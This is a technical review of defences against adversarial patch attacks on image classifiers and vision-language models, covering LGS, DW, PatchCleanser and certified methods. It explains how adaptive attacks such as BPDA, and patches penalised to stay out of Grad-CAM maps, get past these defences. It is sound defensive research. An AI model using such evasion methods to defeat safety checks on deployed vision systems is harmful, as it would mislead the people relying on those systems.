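$$I(u) = \frac{\sum_v w(u,v)\,\big[I(v) + \nabla I(v)\cdot(u-v)\big]}{\sum_v w(u,v)}.$$

Here $I(v)$ is the value of a known pixel, $\nabla I(v)$ is the image gradient at that pixel, and $w(u,v)$ is a weight. The method extends the local slope from each known pixel to $u$ and takes a weighted average of the results. Suppose the values along a row rise from 100 to 110 to 120 and then reach the patch. Extending the slope from the pixel with value 120 gives 130 for the first missing pixel, and so does extending it from the pixel with value 110, two steps away. The estimate is 130 regardless of the weights. The filled area continues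 smoothly from its surroundings, though it may not resemble what the patch covered.

No real defender is told where the distortion is. Naseer and colleagues point out that an attacker who revealed the location would no longer be a threat. The non-blind results are still a useful baseline because they show how much damage remains when the defender doesn't have to search for the distortion.

### Finding the patch

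The blind defence first classifies the picture, then computes a guided backpropagation map for the predicted label, which is wrong if the picture has been attacked. Pixels whose saliency exceeds a threshold $\mu$ count as salient.

The salient pixels inside a patch usually have gaps between them, so the next step joins them up. Dilation grows every salient region by a small amount, and erosion then shrinks it by the same amount. Take a row in which 1 marks a salient pixel:

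| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Growing each region by one pixel fills a one-pixel gap but not a three-pixel gap, and shrinking the regions afterwards restores their outer edges. Closely packed pixels merge into a solid block, while a lone pixel returns to its original size. Hayes's paper reverses the usual names, calling the growing step erosion and the shrinking step dilation, but its formulas apply the steps in the right order for filling gaps.

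The defence then deletes every region with an area below a second threshold, $\phi$, and fills the gaps again. It turns the remaining regions into a mask $m$, which is 0 on these suspicious regions and 1 elsewhere, and gives the classifier $x \odot m$, in which the suspicious pixels are black. Anyone who reimplements the method has to correct the published pseudocode, which inverts the mask once too often and, as written, would keep the patch and black out the rest of the picture.

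Hayes justified this procedure by claiming that a small area of an attacked picture determines the label almost entirely, so the influential pixels are densely clustered, whereas in a natural picture they are "more sparsely distributed". The defence misses the patch if the first claim is wrong, and blacks out part of a natural picture if the second is wrong.

### Results on VGG-19

Hayes tested the blind defence on the network VGG19 with 400 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. The attacker knew the network but not the defence when preparing the patches. The targeted attacks aimed for a random wrong class and stopped when the network gave that class 90% confidence. The table gives the percentage of LaVAN attacks that each version repaired.

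| Patch area | Untargeted, location known | Untargeted, blind | Targeted, location known | Targeted, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.0 | 63.0 | 99.2 | 98.0 |
| 5% | 93.5 | 40.3 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| 10% | 88.0 | 30.1 | 88.0 | 67.2 |
| 25% | 68.5 | 13.6 | 68.5 | 15.3 |

When the defence was given the patch's location, the kind of attack made almost no difference, because inpainting discards everything inside the patch. The drop from 98.0% to 63.0% for the smallest patches must therefore come from the search for the patch.

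The untargeted attacks were harder to find because they were weaker. Hayes aimed them at the network's second choice and stopped as soon as the label changed. Suppose a network scores a photograph of a cat 0.45 for "tabby" and 0.40 for "tiger cat". The patch only has to reverse that small difference, and most of the evidence for "tiger cat" still comes from the cat. A saliency map for the new label will then mark the cat as well as the patch, and the patch may fall below the threshold. If a targeted attack has to change the label to "volcano", the cat provides little evidence for it, so nearly all the influence has to come from the patch.

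Hayes concluded that the defence works well against strong attacks. But greater confidence does not always make a patch easier to find. When targeted attacks had to reach 99% confidence instead of 90%, the repair rate for 2% patches fell slightly, from 98.0% to 93.5%. The evidence that strong attacks are easier to catch comes from comparing targeted with untargeted attacks, and that advantage almost disappears for 25% patches.

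The search may miss large patches for a related reason. The attack stops at the same confidence whatever the size of the patch, so a patch covering 25% of the picture can spread its influence over more than twelve times as many pixels as one covering 2%. Fewer pixels may then pass the threshold $\mu$, and the mask may cover only parts of the patch. Some of the loss at 25% comes from the missing quarter of the picture rather than from the search, since the defence repaired only 68.5% of the pictures even when given the location. The blind version also leaves a black area where the non-blind version paints a plausible background. The equal results for targeted patches at 5% suggest that this matters little for small patches, but it could matter more at 25%.

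The size limit is a serious problem when defending against Brown patches, which must cover about 10% of the picture to work reliably. Against a Brown patch with the target "toaster", the blind defence repaired 95.9% of successful attacks when the patch covered 2% of the picture, but only 53.8% when it covered 10%. DW did better in Naseer and colleagues' test on Inception v3, restoring the correct label in 80% of their selected toaster pictures, though LGS restored it in 90.5%.

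### The cost of searching, in infrared images

More recently, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on a different kind of model in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*. They designed a universal patch, a grid of curved lines worn on clothing, to attack infrared vision-language models, which classify thermal images, describe them or answer questions about them. To test the defences, they attacked their infrared adaptation of CLIP, a network that scores a picture against written labels. They used 300 pictures of people and counted an attack as successful if the model chose any label other than "person".

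Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 94.33% of the pictures. Blind DW, which has to search for the patch, reduced this to 45.33%, and DW with the location of the patch reduced it to 24.67%. Blind DW therefore achieved about 70% of the reduction that was possible with the location.

The remaining 24.67% cannot come from a failure to find the patch. One likely cause is that the patch covered part of the person's body, which repairing the area did not restore. In the LGS tests, the patch lay along the border.

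The size of the gap is specific to this setup. Hu and colleagues don't state which saliency map the blind version used. Guided backpropagation was designed for networks with ReLUs, and CLIP's image network uses a different activation function, so a map better suited to CLIP might narrow the gap. They also don't report DW's accuracy on clean infrared pictures, so the benefit of the blind version can't be weighed against any loss of accuracy there.

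### Spreading the same pixels more thinly

Hayes also tested what happens when the influential pixels are not packed together. The attacker knew how the defence worked but had to estimate its thresholds. They could change 2% of the pixels, as before, but scatter them over a larger area. The table shows the results for targeted attacks on VGG19 at 90% confidence, with the second column derived from the first.

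| Area in which the attacker could change pixels | Share of pixels changed within it | Attack success (%) | Attacks repaired by blind DW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | all | 71.1 | 98.0 |
| 5% | 40% | 70.8 | 91.2 |
| 10% | 20% | 72.3 | 73.3 |
| 25% | 8% | 74.1 | 29.9 |
| 100% | 2% | 80.5 | 4.6 |

The attacker changed the same number of pixels every time. As the pixels spread further apart, the attack became slightly more successful, but the repair rate fell from 98.0% to 4.6%. The defence therefore depends on how tightly the influential pixels are packed, not on how many there are or how much they affect the label. Dilation cannot bridge the wider gaps, so each pixel remains a tiny region, which the area threshold deletes.

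How much this matters depends on the attacker's access. Hayes argues that a strict limit to one small area is unrealistic for someone who uploads a picture to an online classifier, because they can change any pixel in the file. An attacker with a printed sticker can change only the area it covers, and a pattern of isolated pixels would have to survive printing and photography. For this attacker, the repair rate of 73.3% within a tenth of the picture is probably more relevant than the 4.6%.

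Hayes took these results to mean that an attacker confined to a small area could not get past the defence. However, *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* later reported successful attacks with compact patches optimised against DW.

### When the dense cluster is the object

The second claim, that influence is sparse in clean images, is harder to defend. Hayes reports that the blind defence misclassifies 12% of clean images. For example, VGG19's accuracy falls from 74.2% to 65.4%. That is a loss of 8.8 percentage points, so the 12% is a share of the images that the network classified correctly without the defence. Hayes notes that the defended network is about as accurate as VGG11, a smaller network in the same family. The non-blind defence doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images, since their masks are empty.

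Naseer and colleagues included DW in their ImageNet tests of LGS, which used Inception v3 and 125 times as many photographs. They found a far greater loss:

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | 2% LaVAN patch | 3% patch | 4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.61 | 11.00 | 2.79 | 0.78 |
| Blind DW | 52.77 | 67.70 | 66.19 | 64.57 |

On balance, DW made the network mislabel about 30% of the pictures it would otherwise have labelled correctly. Chance alone can't explain the difference from Hayes's 12%, because a sample of 400 has a margin of error of only about three percentage points. The choice of network may explain part of the difference, because the threshold $\mu$ is fixed and a value that suits VGG19's saliency maps may mark too much in Inception v3's.

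More surprisingly, the defended network did almost 15 points better on attacked pictures than on clean ones. This is because DW always computes the map for the predicted label. In an attacked picture, that label is the attacker's and the evidence for it is the patch, so DW blacks out the patch in its corner and leaves the object alone. In a clean picture, the predicted label is usually right and the evidence for it is the object, so DW blacks out the salient part of the object if it is dense and large enough. Naseer and colleagues give the same explanation, and Sharma and colleagues raise it as a general weakness of defences based on saliency maps.

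The area threshold cannot solve this problem by itself. VGG19 takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so a patch covering 2% is a square about 32 pixels across. A robin's head could easily fill as much space. A threshold low enough to catch the patch would also catch the head, if the map marked it as densely.

Clean saliency maps mark objects densely enough to locate many of them. Simonyan and colleagues showed this when they introduced the plain gradient map. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background's. A segmentation method then used colour to assign the remaining pixels to the object or the background, and the largest connected object region was taken as the object. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where each entry could make five guesses per picture, this procedure had an error rate of 46.4%.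 The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but that system was trained on pictures with the objects' positions marked, while Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on pictures with only class labels.

Both procedures threshold a saliency map and look for a large connected region, which Simonyan and colleagues use to find the object and Hayes treats as the patch. However, a detail of the Simonyan procedure gives Hayes some support. It needed colour to complete the object's outline because the map may mark only the most distinctive part of the object. Influence in a clean picture is therefore probably patchier than in a LaVAN patch, but it is not scattered at random. Hayes similarly observed at the end of the paper that nearly all the maps of ImageNet pictures contained "thin but continuous regions". Such regions are likely to survive the area threshold if they are long enough, or if dilation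 joins several of them.

The loss on clean pictures determines when the defence is worth using. On the figures of Naseer and colleagues, DW lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 22.84 points and raises it on pictures with a 2% patch by 56.70 points. If $p$ is the share of pictures with a patch, DW improves overall accuracy only when

$$p > \frac{22.84}{22.84 + 56.70} \approx 0.29.$$

More than a quarter of all pictures would have to carry a patch for DW to be worth using, compared with about 7% for LGS with $\lambda = 2.3$. A defender who considers the attacker's errors much more harmful than ordinary ones would accept a lower share, but patches would still have to be far more common for DW than for LGS.

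### Masking only after an alarm

Hayes suggested combining the blind defence with a separate attack detector, so that clean pictures could pass through unchanged. Mu (2024) did this for cars in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*. The attack targets object detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around the cars and people in a scene. It makes those boxes disappear.

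Mu's defence, ADAV, compares the detector's output for the current video frame with its output half a second earlier, and raises an alarm if the mean squared difference exceeds a threshold. The difference averaged 25.5 between two clean frames and 46.9 when a patch had appeared in the second. ADAV computes a guided backpropagation map only after an alarm, and does so for the difference between the two outputs rather than for a class score. It then adds up the saliency in squares of 20 by 20 pixels and masks the squares whose total is unusually high for that frame.

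A false alarm need not do harm, because a clean frame may have no square that stands out. ADAV caught 95% of the frames with large patches, but its reported accuracy and precision imply that it also raised an alarm on roughly a fifth of the clean frames in that test. Despite these false alarms, ADAV did little damage to the detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects without drawing false boxes. On clean video, the score fell from 0.46 to 0.44 with ADAV and to 0.38 with LGS. On attacked video, it rose from 0.22 to 0.36 with ADAV and to 0.30 with LGS.

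ADAV replaces Hayes's claim about clean saliency maps with the assumption that a clean scene changes little in half a second. It also assumes that the first half-second of video is clean. It caught only 52% of frames with a small patch, and it stores the output of every frame it passes as a reference for later ones. A patch that grows slowly as the car approaches could therefore enter the reference before ADAV detects it.

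Even when the alarm is reliable, the saliency map may highlight the wrong region. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) describes this problem in models that control robots from camera images. The defence raises an alarm when the robot's position according to the model's visual features differs from its position according to the joint sensors. It then uses a version of SmoothGrad to find the pixels responsible for the mismatch. The values were high on both the patch and the real robot, since both affect the comparison.

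Wang and colleagues separated the two by using the robot's joint sensors to work out where it should appear in the picture, then excluding that area from the saliency map. A classifier that receives single photographs has no sensor to locate the object. The exclusion could also prevent the defence from detecting a patch stuck to the robot's arm.

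## Retests by attackers who know the defence

Attackers optimised most of the patches in the tests so far against the classifier alone. But an attacker can read how LGS or DW works and optimise a new patch against the defence as well. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. They examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed robustness even against an attacker with full knowledge. Seven of the defences relied on depriving the attacker of useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues found better ways to estimate those gradients, and broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly.

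### Getting a gradient through the defence

LGS and DW each apply a transformation $T$ to the image $x$ before it reaches the classifier $f$, so the attacker needs the gradient of $f(T(x))$ with respect to the patch's pixels. When $T$ is smooth, the attacker can compute this gradient by backpropagating through both functions, which is often enough to break the defence. A hard threshold in $T$ makes this difficult because its output is constant except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show how to change the patch.

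BPDA gets around this by replacing the awkward step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. The simplest replacement is the identity, which leaves the picture as it is:

$$\nabla_x f(T(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=T(\hat x)}.$$

The attacker applies the defence to the current picture $\hat x$, computes the classifier's input gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to adjust $\hat x$. Each step is only approximate, so the attack often needs more steps. The attacker must also use the replacement only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed.

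The identity is a good stand-in for $T$ only if $T(x) \approx x$, as with light denoising. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) treats this condition as BPDA's weakness and recommends preprocessing that violates it. Such preprocessing may withstand BPDA with the identity but still fail against an attacker who has a better approximation of $T$.

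### Two tests of LGS

Naseer and colleagues tested their defence, LGS, against BPDA. They took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and optimised a LaVAN patch of 42 by 42 pixels against each defence, with the same target, position and number of steps. The attack succeeded 88% of the time with no defence, 75% with a median filter and 73.3% with JPEG compression, but only 18% with LGS. They concluded that LGS suppresses the patch so strongly that little gradient is left for BPDA to use.

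Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. They used the same networks as the original papers (Inception v3 for LGS and VGG19 for DW) and placed patches only in the corners of the image. The table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly.

| Defence | Attacker | 42×42 patch | 52×52 patch | 60×60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
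| LGS | ignores the defence | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| LGS | optimises against it | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| DW | ignores the defence | 56 | 49 | 45 |
| DW | optimises against it | 13 | 8 | 5 |

The first row roughly reproduces the original LGS results, so a faulty copy of the defence is an unlikely explanation. However, Naseer and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it produced the attacker's chosen label, whereas any wrong label lowers the accuracy in the table. An 18% success rate by their measure can therefore leave accuracy below 82%, so the real gap is somewhat smaller than it looks.

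The more important difference is probably how each attacker computed the gradient. Naseer and colleagues describe BPDA as ignoring the defence on the backward pass, which amounts to treating it as the identity function. Chiang and colleagues backpropagated through the smoothing formula, $T(x) = x \odot (1 - \lambda g(x))$. The windows and the threshold had no usable derivative, but the formula alone gave the attack enough information.

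Suppose a pixel has value 0.6, its neighbour is fixed at 0.2, and the largest jump in the picture is 1, so that $g = 0.4$. If the window is over the threshold and $\lambda = 2.3$, LGS reduces the pixel to 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048. An attacker who wants the classifier to receive a brighter pixel and uses the identity will raise the value, say to 0.61. This increases the jump, so LGS darkens the pixel further, to about 0.035. An attacker who differentiates through the formula will lower the value instead. At 0.32, the jump is only 0.12 and the classifier receives about 0.23, almost five times as much as before. The identity gives the wrong direction here because LGS changes a sharp pixel too much for $T(x) \approx x$ to hold.

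The median filter and JPEG compression change the picture much less, which may be why the same BPDA attack worked against them. The median filter had done surprisingly well against ordinary LaVAN patches, but it lost most of its protection once the attacker optimised with the filter in place.

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a similar contrast for networks that imitate how the eye samples a scene. Attacks that used the full model's gradient always worked better than BPDA with the identity, but they were compared on only two images. Neither LGS paper compares both kinds of attack on the same patches, so the explanation remains an inference.

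For DW, Chiang and colleagues did use the identity, and it was enough. DW leaves every pixel outside its mask unchanged, so the identity is correct for any part of the patch that the mask misses, and the attacker can strengthen that part.

Naseer and colleagues also attacked DW with BPDA and succeeded 25.6% of the time, but it is unclear which version they tested. They write that they gave the defence the patch's location, but the caption of their results refers to the blind version. The 25.6% rate fits the blind version better, because if the defence had replaced the whole patch, the attacker's pixels could not have influenced the label, and a targeted attack should almost never have succeeded.

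The retest used patches that were no larger than the originals and were placed equally favourably for the defender. LaVAN patches are sharp and produce a dense cluster in the saliency map because the attacker's objective discourages neither. Once the objective includes the defence, the optimisation finds patches that change the label without triggering the defence. Attacks that ignore LGS and DW therefore typically produce the patterns these defences rely on, but an attack can succeed without producing them.

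On small pictures, a defence could make a classifier less accurate under attack than it was with no defence. Chiang and colleagues attacked classifiers for CIFAR-10 with patches of 2 by 2 pixels, this time placed anywhere in the picture. Accuracy was 25.4% without a defence. With DW, it was 43.3% against an attacker who ignored the defence and 20.2% against one who optimised against it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy was 80.1% without a defence. With LGS, it was 90.0% against an attacker who ignored the defence and 60.7% against one who optimised against it. Chiang and colleagues add that both defences depend heavily on their settings and that neither original paper gives a procedure for choosing them.

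### A retest on traffic signs

*Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (Chen and Wei, 2023) reports a much better result for LGS. The tests used 800 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, a ResNet-50 classifier and patches covering 5% of each photograph. The table gives the accuracy with and without BPDA. The figures without BPDA are for patches made for individual photographs.

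| Defence | Brown patch | Brown patch with BPDA | LaVAN patch | LaVAN patch with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.38 | 4.38 | 2.63 | 8.75 |
| DW | 79.88 | 5.00 | 67.88 | 15.00 |
| LGS | 82.38 | 77.37 | 85.25 | 68.50 |
| RLID (Chen and Wei's own) | 91.25 | 89.38 | 89.13 | 88.00 |

DW collapsed, while LGS lost little against the Brown patch but about 17 percentage points against LaVAN. Chen and Wei put the loss at about seven points, which fits only the Brown patch.

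Chen and Wei do not specify which function replaced each defence on the backward pass. If they used the identity, their results are consistent with the retest on ImageNet, where the identity was enough to break DW but Chiang and colleagues needed the smoothing formula for LGS. The attack may also have stopped too early, since Chen and Wei limited their main attacks to 100 iterations, a tenth of the maximum Naseer and colleagues allowed.

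The pictures probably helped LGS too. Chen and Wei enlarged many of the signs, some from about 90 pixels across to 256, which makes neighbouring pixels more alike. This leaves LGS little clean detail to damage, and accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 97.37% to 95.75%. With 43 distinct classes instead of 1,000, the attacker may also need to get more of the patch past the smoothing to change the label. The result is weak evidence that LGS can withstand an attacker who differentiates through it, though it is good evidence that LGS suits enlarged traffic signs.

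Chen and Wei's defence, RLID, is a trained network that finds a patch from its edges and from abnormal values in the classifier's later layers, then paints over it. It lost only a point or two under BPDA. However, Chen and Wei found that it worked much less well on patches with smoother edges than those in its training data, or with very different shapes, both of which an attacker can control.

They also tried an attack that takes an ordinary printed sticker and searches for the position where it does the most harm, without optimising the sticker's pattern. The attack reduced accuracy to 29.50%, and LGS restored it only to 56.75%. The attacker did not need to know anything about LGS, because nothing in the attack makes the sticker unusually sharp.

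### Certified defences: interval bounds

After breaking both defences, Chiang and colleagues proposed a certified defence that makes no assumption about how a patch looks. A certified defence provides a proof, for a given picture, that no patch up to a certain size can change its label. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It is a lower limit on the classifier's accuracy on those test pictures under any attack within the stated bounds.

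Their method, interval bound propagation, gives each pixel a range of possible values. Pixels under the patch can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the others keep their actual values. The method then works out the range of every number in the network, layer by layer. For a layer that computes $Wz + b$, where the inputs have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, the outputs lie between

$$Wc + b - |W|\,r \quad\text{and}\quad Wc + b + |W|\,r.$$

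Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1$, and the pixels are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The lead is 1.4. If the attacker can set the third pixel to any value from 0 to 1, a range with midpoint and half-width 0.5, the lead lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The lowest possible leads when the attacker replaces the first or second pixel instead are 0.6 and 0.7. The lead is positive in every case, so the picture is certified against any change to one pixel.

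In a deep network, the ranges widen from layer to layer, and the proof fails unless training has kept them narrow. That training is slow because every possible patch position needs its own set of ranges. Chiang and colleagues estimated that it would take almost 15 days for their largest CIFAR-10 network, so they trained on a sample of positions instead. The resulting network reached 30.3% certified accuracy against patches of 5 by 5 pixels, about 2.4% of the picture. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 47.8%, compared with about 89% for the same design without this training. Chiang and colleagues considered the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

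### PatchCleanser: hiding the patch

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, made certification practical on ImageNet by treating the classifier as a black box. Their defence uses a set of masks, normally 36, whose size and spacing ensure that at least one mask completely covers any patch up to an assumed size. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Black out each mask's area in turn and classify the 36 resulting pictures. If all the labels agree, return that label.
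2. Otherwise, take each picture whose label differs from the majority and add every mask in turn as a second one. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

The guarantee applies to any picture that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. When an attacker adds a patch to such a picture, some first mask hides it, so at least one of the 36 labels is right and the first step can't return a wrong one. A wrong minority label fails the second step, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. If the right label is in the minority, it passes when the first mask hides the patch, because the patch then stays hidden whichever second mask is added. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the patch looks like, so an attacker can't defeat it by optimising the patch's pattern.

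PatchCleanser reached 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet with a vision transformer, against a patch covering 2% of the picture. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 83.9%, less than a percentage point below that of the undefended network. Its main drawback is that it takes about 672 milliseconds per picture. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was 44.3%.

The defender also has to assume a maximum patch size and a patch shape, which *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) criticises. The guarantee doesn't hold for larger patches, and allowing more shapes or more patches lowers certified accuracy. In a test on 500 pictures, certified accuracy was 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the picture, 49.8% against any rectangle of that area and 45.8% against two such squares. The check also requires the true label, so Xiang and colleagues can say what share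 of a test set is safe, but not whether an individual picture is safe once the classifier is in use.

PatchCleanser still needs a clean image to remain recognisable with any two masks on it, and traffic signs often don't. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of German signs with normally trained networks. One mask could hide the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 50 or 80, and with one network it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs. Training the networks on masked signs raised certified accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.0%. A failed assumption in PatchCleanser shows up before deployment as low certified accuracy, whereas one in LGS does not.

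### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends certification to multi-label classifiers, still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single-label ones. Better training has brought modest gains. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites 64.9% certified accuracy on ImageNet for the strongest earlier transformer-based method, again with a patch covering 2% of the image.

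The paper that proposes CertMask reports 75.5% certified and 84.5% clean accuracy for it. The defence uses a single round of masks, placed so that each possible patch is covered by six of them. If the labels disagree, it returns a label that occurs exactly six times. The paper's proofs concern only the placement of the masks and do not show that the vote always returns the right label. An attacker who could give the right label a seventh vote would defeat the rule, so the 75.5% is not yet a guarantee comparable to PatchCleanser's 62.1%. The single round may still require a lot of computation, because the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks for this setting.

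In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) replace the true label in PatchCleanser's check with the classifier's own prediction, so that the check can run on pictures as they arrive. They prove that this version can never certify a successfully attacked picture if it would have certified the clean original, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original label, which contradicts the attacked picture's label. MRCert instead uses up to four masks at once to detect whether the picture already contains a patch, and can certify the label it recovers. On ImageNet, with patches 16 pixels across, it achieved 35.1% certified accuracy on attacked pictures, while PatchCURE, a more recent masking defence than PatchCleanser, failed completely.

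## Whether a classifier's gradients point at the distortion

PatchCleanser and similar masking defences work without locating the patch, but they classify every picture dozens of times. A saliency map could narrow the search to one or two regions, as long as the patch shows up in it. Hayes's defence, DW, and the versions of LGS that use a saliency map depend on the patch showing up, but measurements of whether it does conflict. In one test on Inception v3, the most active part of the map almost never overlapped the patch. In another on VGG19, the patch held three quarters of the map's total saliency.

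### Gradient steps that undo the error

Brown and colleagues believed that their patch exploits the way classifiers learn. A photograph may contain several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so the network has to pick out the most salient object. They thought the patch determines the label because it is far more salient than real objects, but they did not measure this.

Karmon and colleagues tested the idea by trying to undo the error. They took a picture with a patch and changed all its pixels in small gradient steps that raised the score of the original label, until Inception v3 returned that label. They summed the absolute size of the steps at each pixel to make a map, a cumulative version of the plain gradient map. They also made maps from steps that lowered the score of the attacker's label instead.

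If the patch were the most salient part of the image, most of the correction should fall on it. For a killer whale that the network had labelled "baseball", much of the correction fell on the patch, but a lot also fell on the whale's body. For a sports car labelled "iPod" with 98% confidence, the correction accentuated the front of the car and barely changed the patch.

Karmon and colleagues then repeated the test on 2,800 pictures. They used two universal patches for each of 14 target classes, one with legal pixel values and one with unrestricted values, and placed each of the 28 patches in the bottom right corner of 100 photographs. They scored every window of 42 by 42 pixels, the size of the patch, by either its largest value or the sum of its values. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the top-scoring window overlapped the patch at all.

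| Pixel values in the patch | Direction of the steps | Scored by largest value | Scored by sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | towards the original label | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Unrestricted | away from the attacker's label | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Legal | towards the original label | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Legal | away from the attacker's label | 0.7 | 5.2 |

These figures need a chance level for comparison. A 42-pixel window has 258 possible positions along each side of a 299-pixel picture, and in 42 of them it reaches a patch in the corner. A window in a random position therefore overlaps the patch with probability

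$$\left(\frac{42}{258}\right)^2 \approx 2.65\%.$$

Only the two sums for legal patches exceed the chance level, and they are about twice as high. The other six figures are well below it. The chance level is less clear for the largest-value score, because every window that contains the brightest pixel gets the same score. Chance would give between 2.0% and 7.7%, depending on which of these windows the program picks, but even 2.0% is above the measured figures.

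Most of these maps therefore pointed away from the patch. The patch's position may partly explain this, since the corner of a photograph usually shows background, where the map of a clean picture is probably dim too. Karmon and colleagues give no figures for clean pictures, so we can't tell how much this matters. The test is also strict, because a patch in the second most active window counts as a miss. A detector that accepts every region above a threshold could still find such a patch.

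### The share of Grad-CAM inside the patch

Subramanya and colleagues measured how much of a Grad-CAM map lies inside the patch. They rescaled each map so that its values added up to 1, then summed the values inside the patch to get what they called the energy ratio. Their patches covered 8.2% of each image (64 by 64 pixels out of 224 by 224), so a uniform map would have an energy ratio of 8.2%.

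They made a separate patch for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, placed it in the top left corner and used it to attack a version of VGG19. Ordinary targeted patches contained 76.26% of the energy on average, more than nine times their share of the area, while untargeted patches contained 50.87%. Hayes had also found untargeted patches harder to locate.

### How both results can hold

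The gradient steps show which pixel changes would alter the label, whereas Grad-CAM locates the features that support the current label.

Grad-CAM's side of this is easiest to see in a network that averages each of its last feature maps $A^k$ over the $Z$ grid cells and then computes a weighted sum:

$$S_c = b + \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}.$$

The derivative of $S_c$ with respect to any cell of $A^k$ is $w_k/Z$, so Grad-CAM gives the whole feature map the weight $\alpha_k = w_k/Z$. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the cells of its map therefore sum to $S_c - b$, the score minus a constant. The map divides this sum among the places in the grid where the features occur. This division is only approximate for VGG19, which has several more layers after its feature maps.

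An input gradient does not divide the score among the pixels, and it can be almost zero at a pixel that contributes a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of saliency methods, illustrates this with the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises steeply at first and is nearly flat by $x = 1$. This flattening is called saturation. We can extend the example to a picture with two regions, where $x$ is the strength of some pattern in each region and the score is the sum of the two values of $f$.

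| | Patch | Another region |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the pattern, $x$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to the score, $f(x)$ | 0.993 | 0.393 |
| Fall in the score if the pattern is removed | 0.993 | 0.393 |
| Gradient, $f'(x)$ | 0.034 | 3.03 |

The patch contributes two and a half times as much as the other region, but its gradient is 90 times smaller. If the values of $f$ are the network's late features, Grad-CAM will highlight the patch and the input gradient will highlight the other region.

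Karmon and colleagues' figures give this explanation limited support. Their unrestricted patches produced the target label more often than the legal ones, but scoring the map's windows by sum located them far less often. We would expect this if a stronger patch pushes the network further into saturation. However, when the windows were scored by largest value, the results for the two kinds of patch hardly differed.

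Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that saliency methods fail when people use them to answer questions the methods were not designed for. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They find it unsurprising that methods that compute different quantities disagree, and argue that this does not show that either method is faulty.

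Subramanya and colleagues also used a different network, patches that covered four times as much of the picture, and a separate patch for each photograph instead of universal ones. Neither group computed both maps for the same patches, so we don't know how much each difference matters.

The network alone probably isn't the explanation, because other researchers have located local distortions in Inception v3 from its gradients. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, divided 112 of their own photographs into segments by colour. They then added faint noise to one segment at a time until the network's label was "wolf spider". This produced 608 attacked pictures, with up to ten different locations in the same photograph. They compared three methods by how well the most influential pixels matched the attacked segment:

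- plain input gradients
- guided backpropagation
- LIME, which makes many altered copies of a picture and fits a simple model of how each segment affects the label

LIME, guided backpropagation and plain gradients all did clearly better than a random choice of pixels. Ranked from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), LIME averaged 1.36, guided backpropagation 2.06 and plain gradients 2.58. LIME had an advantage because it selects whole segments and the attacks also filled whole segments, although the two segmentations were not identical. Faint noise, unlike a patch, barely changes the pixels, so it may leave the network in a region where the gradient is still informative. The study therefore shows that input gradients can reveal a local attack, but not that they will reveal a LaVAN patch.

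### Patches that stay out of the map

Even when Grad-CAM highlights an ordinary adversarial patch, it may miss one designed to evade it. To hide their patches, Subramanya and colleagues added a penalty for Grad-CAM energy inside the patch to the usual attack objective. The table compares ordinary patches with these hidden ones. A targeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts the attacker's chosen label, and an untargeted attack succeeds if the predicted label changes at all.

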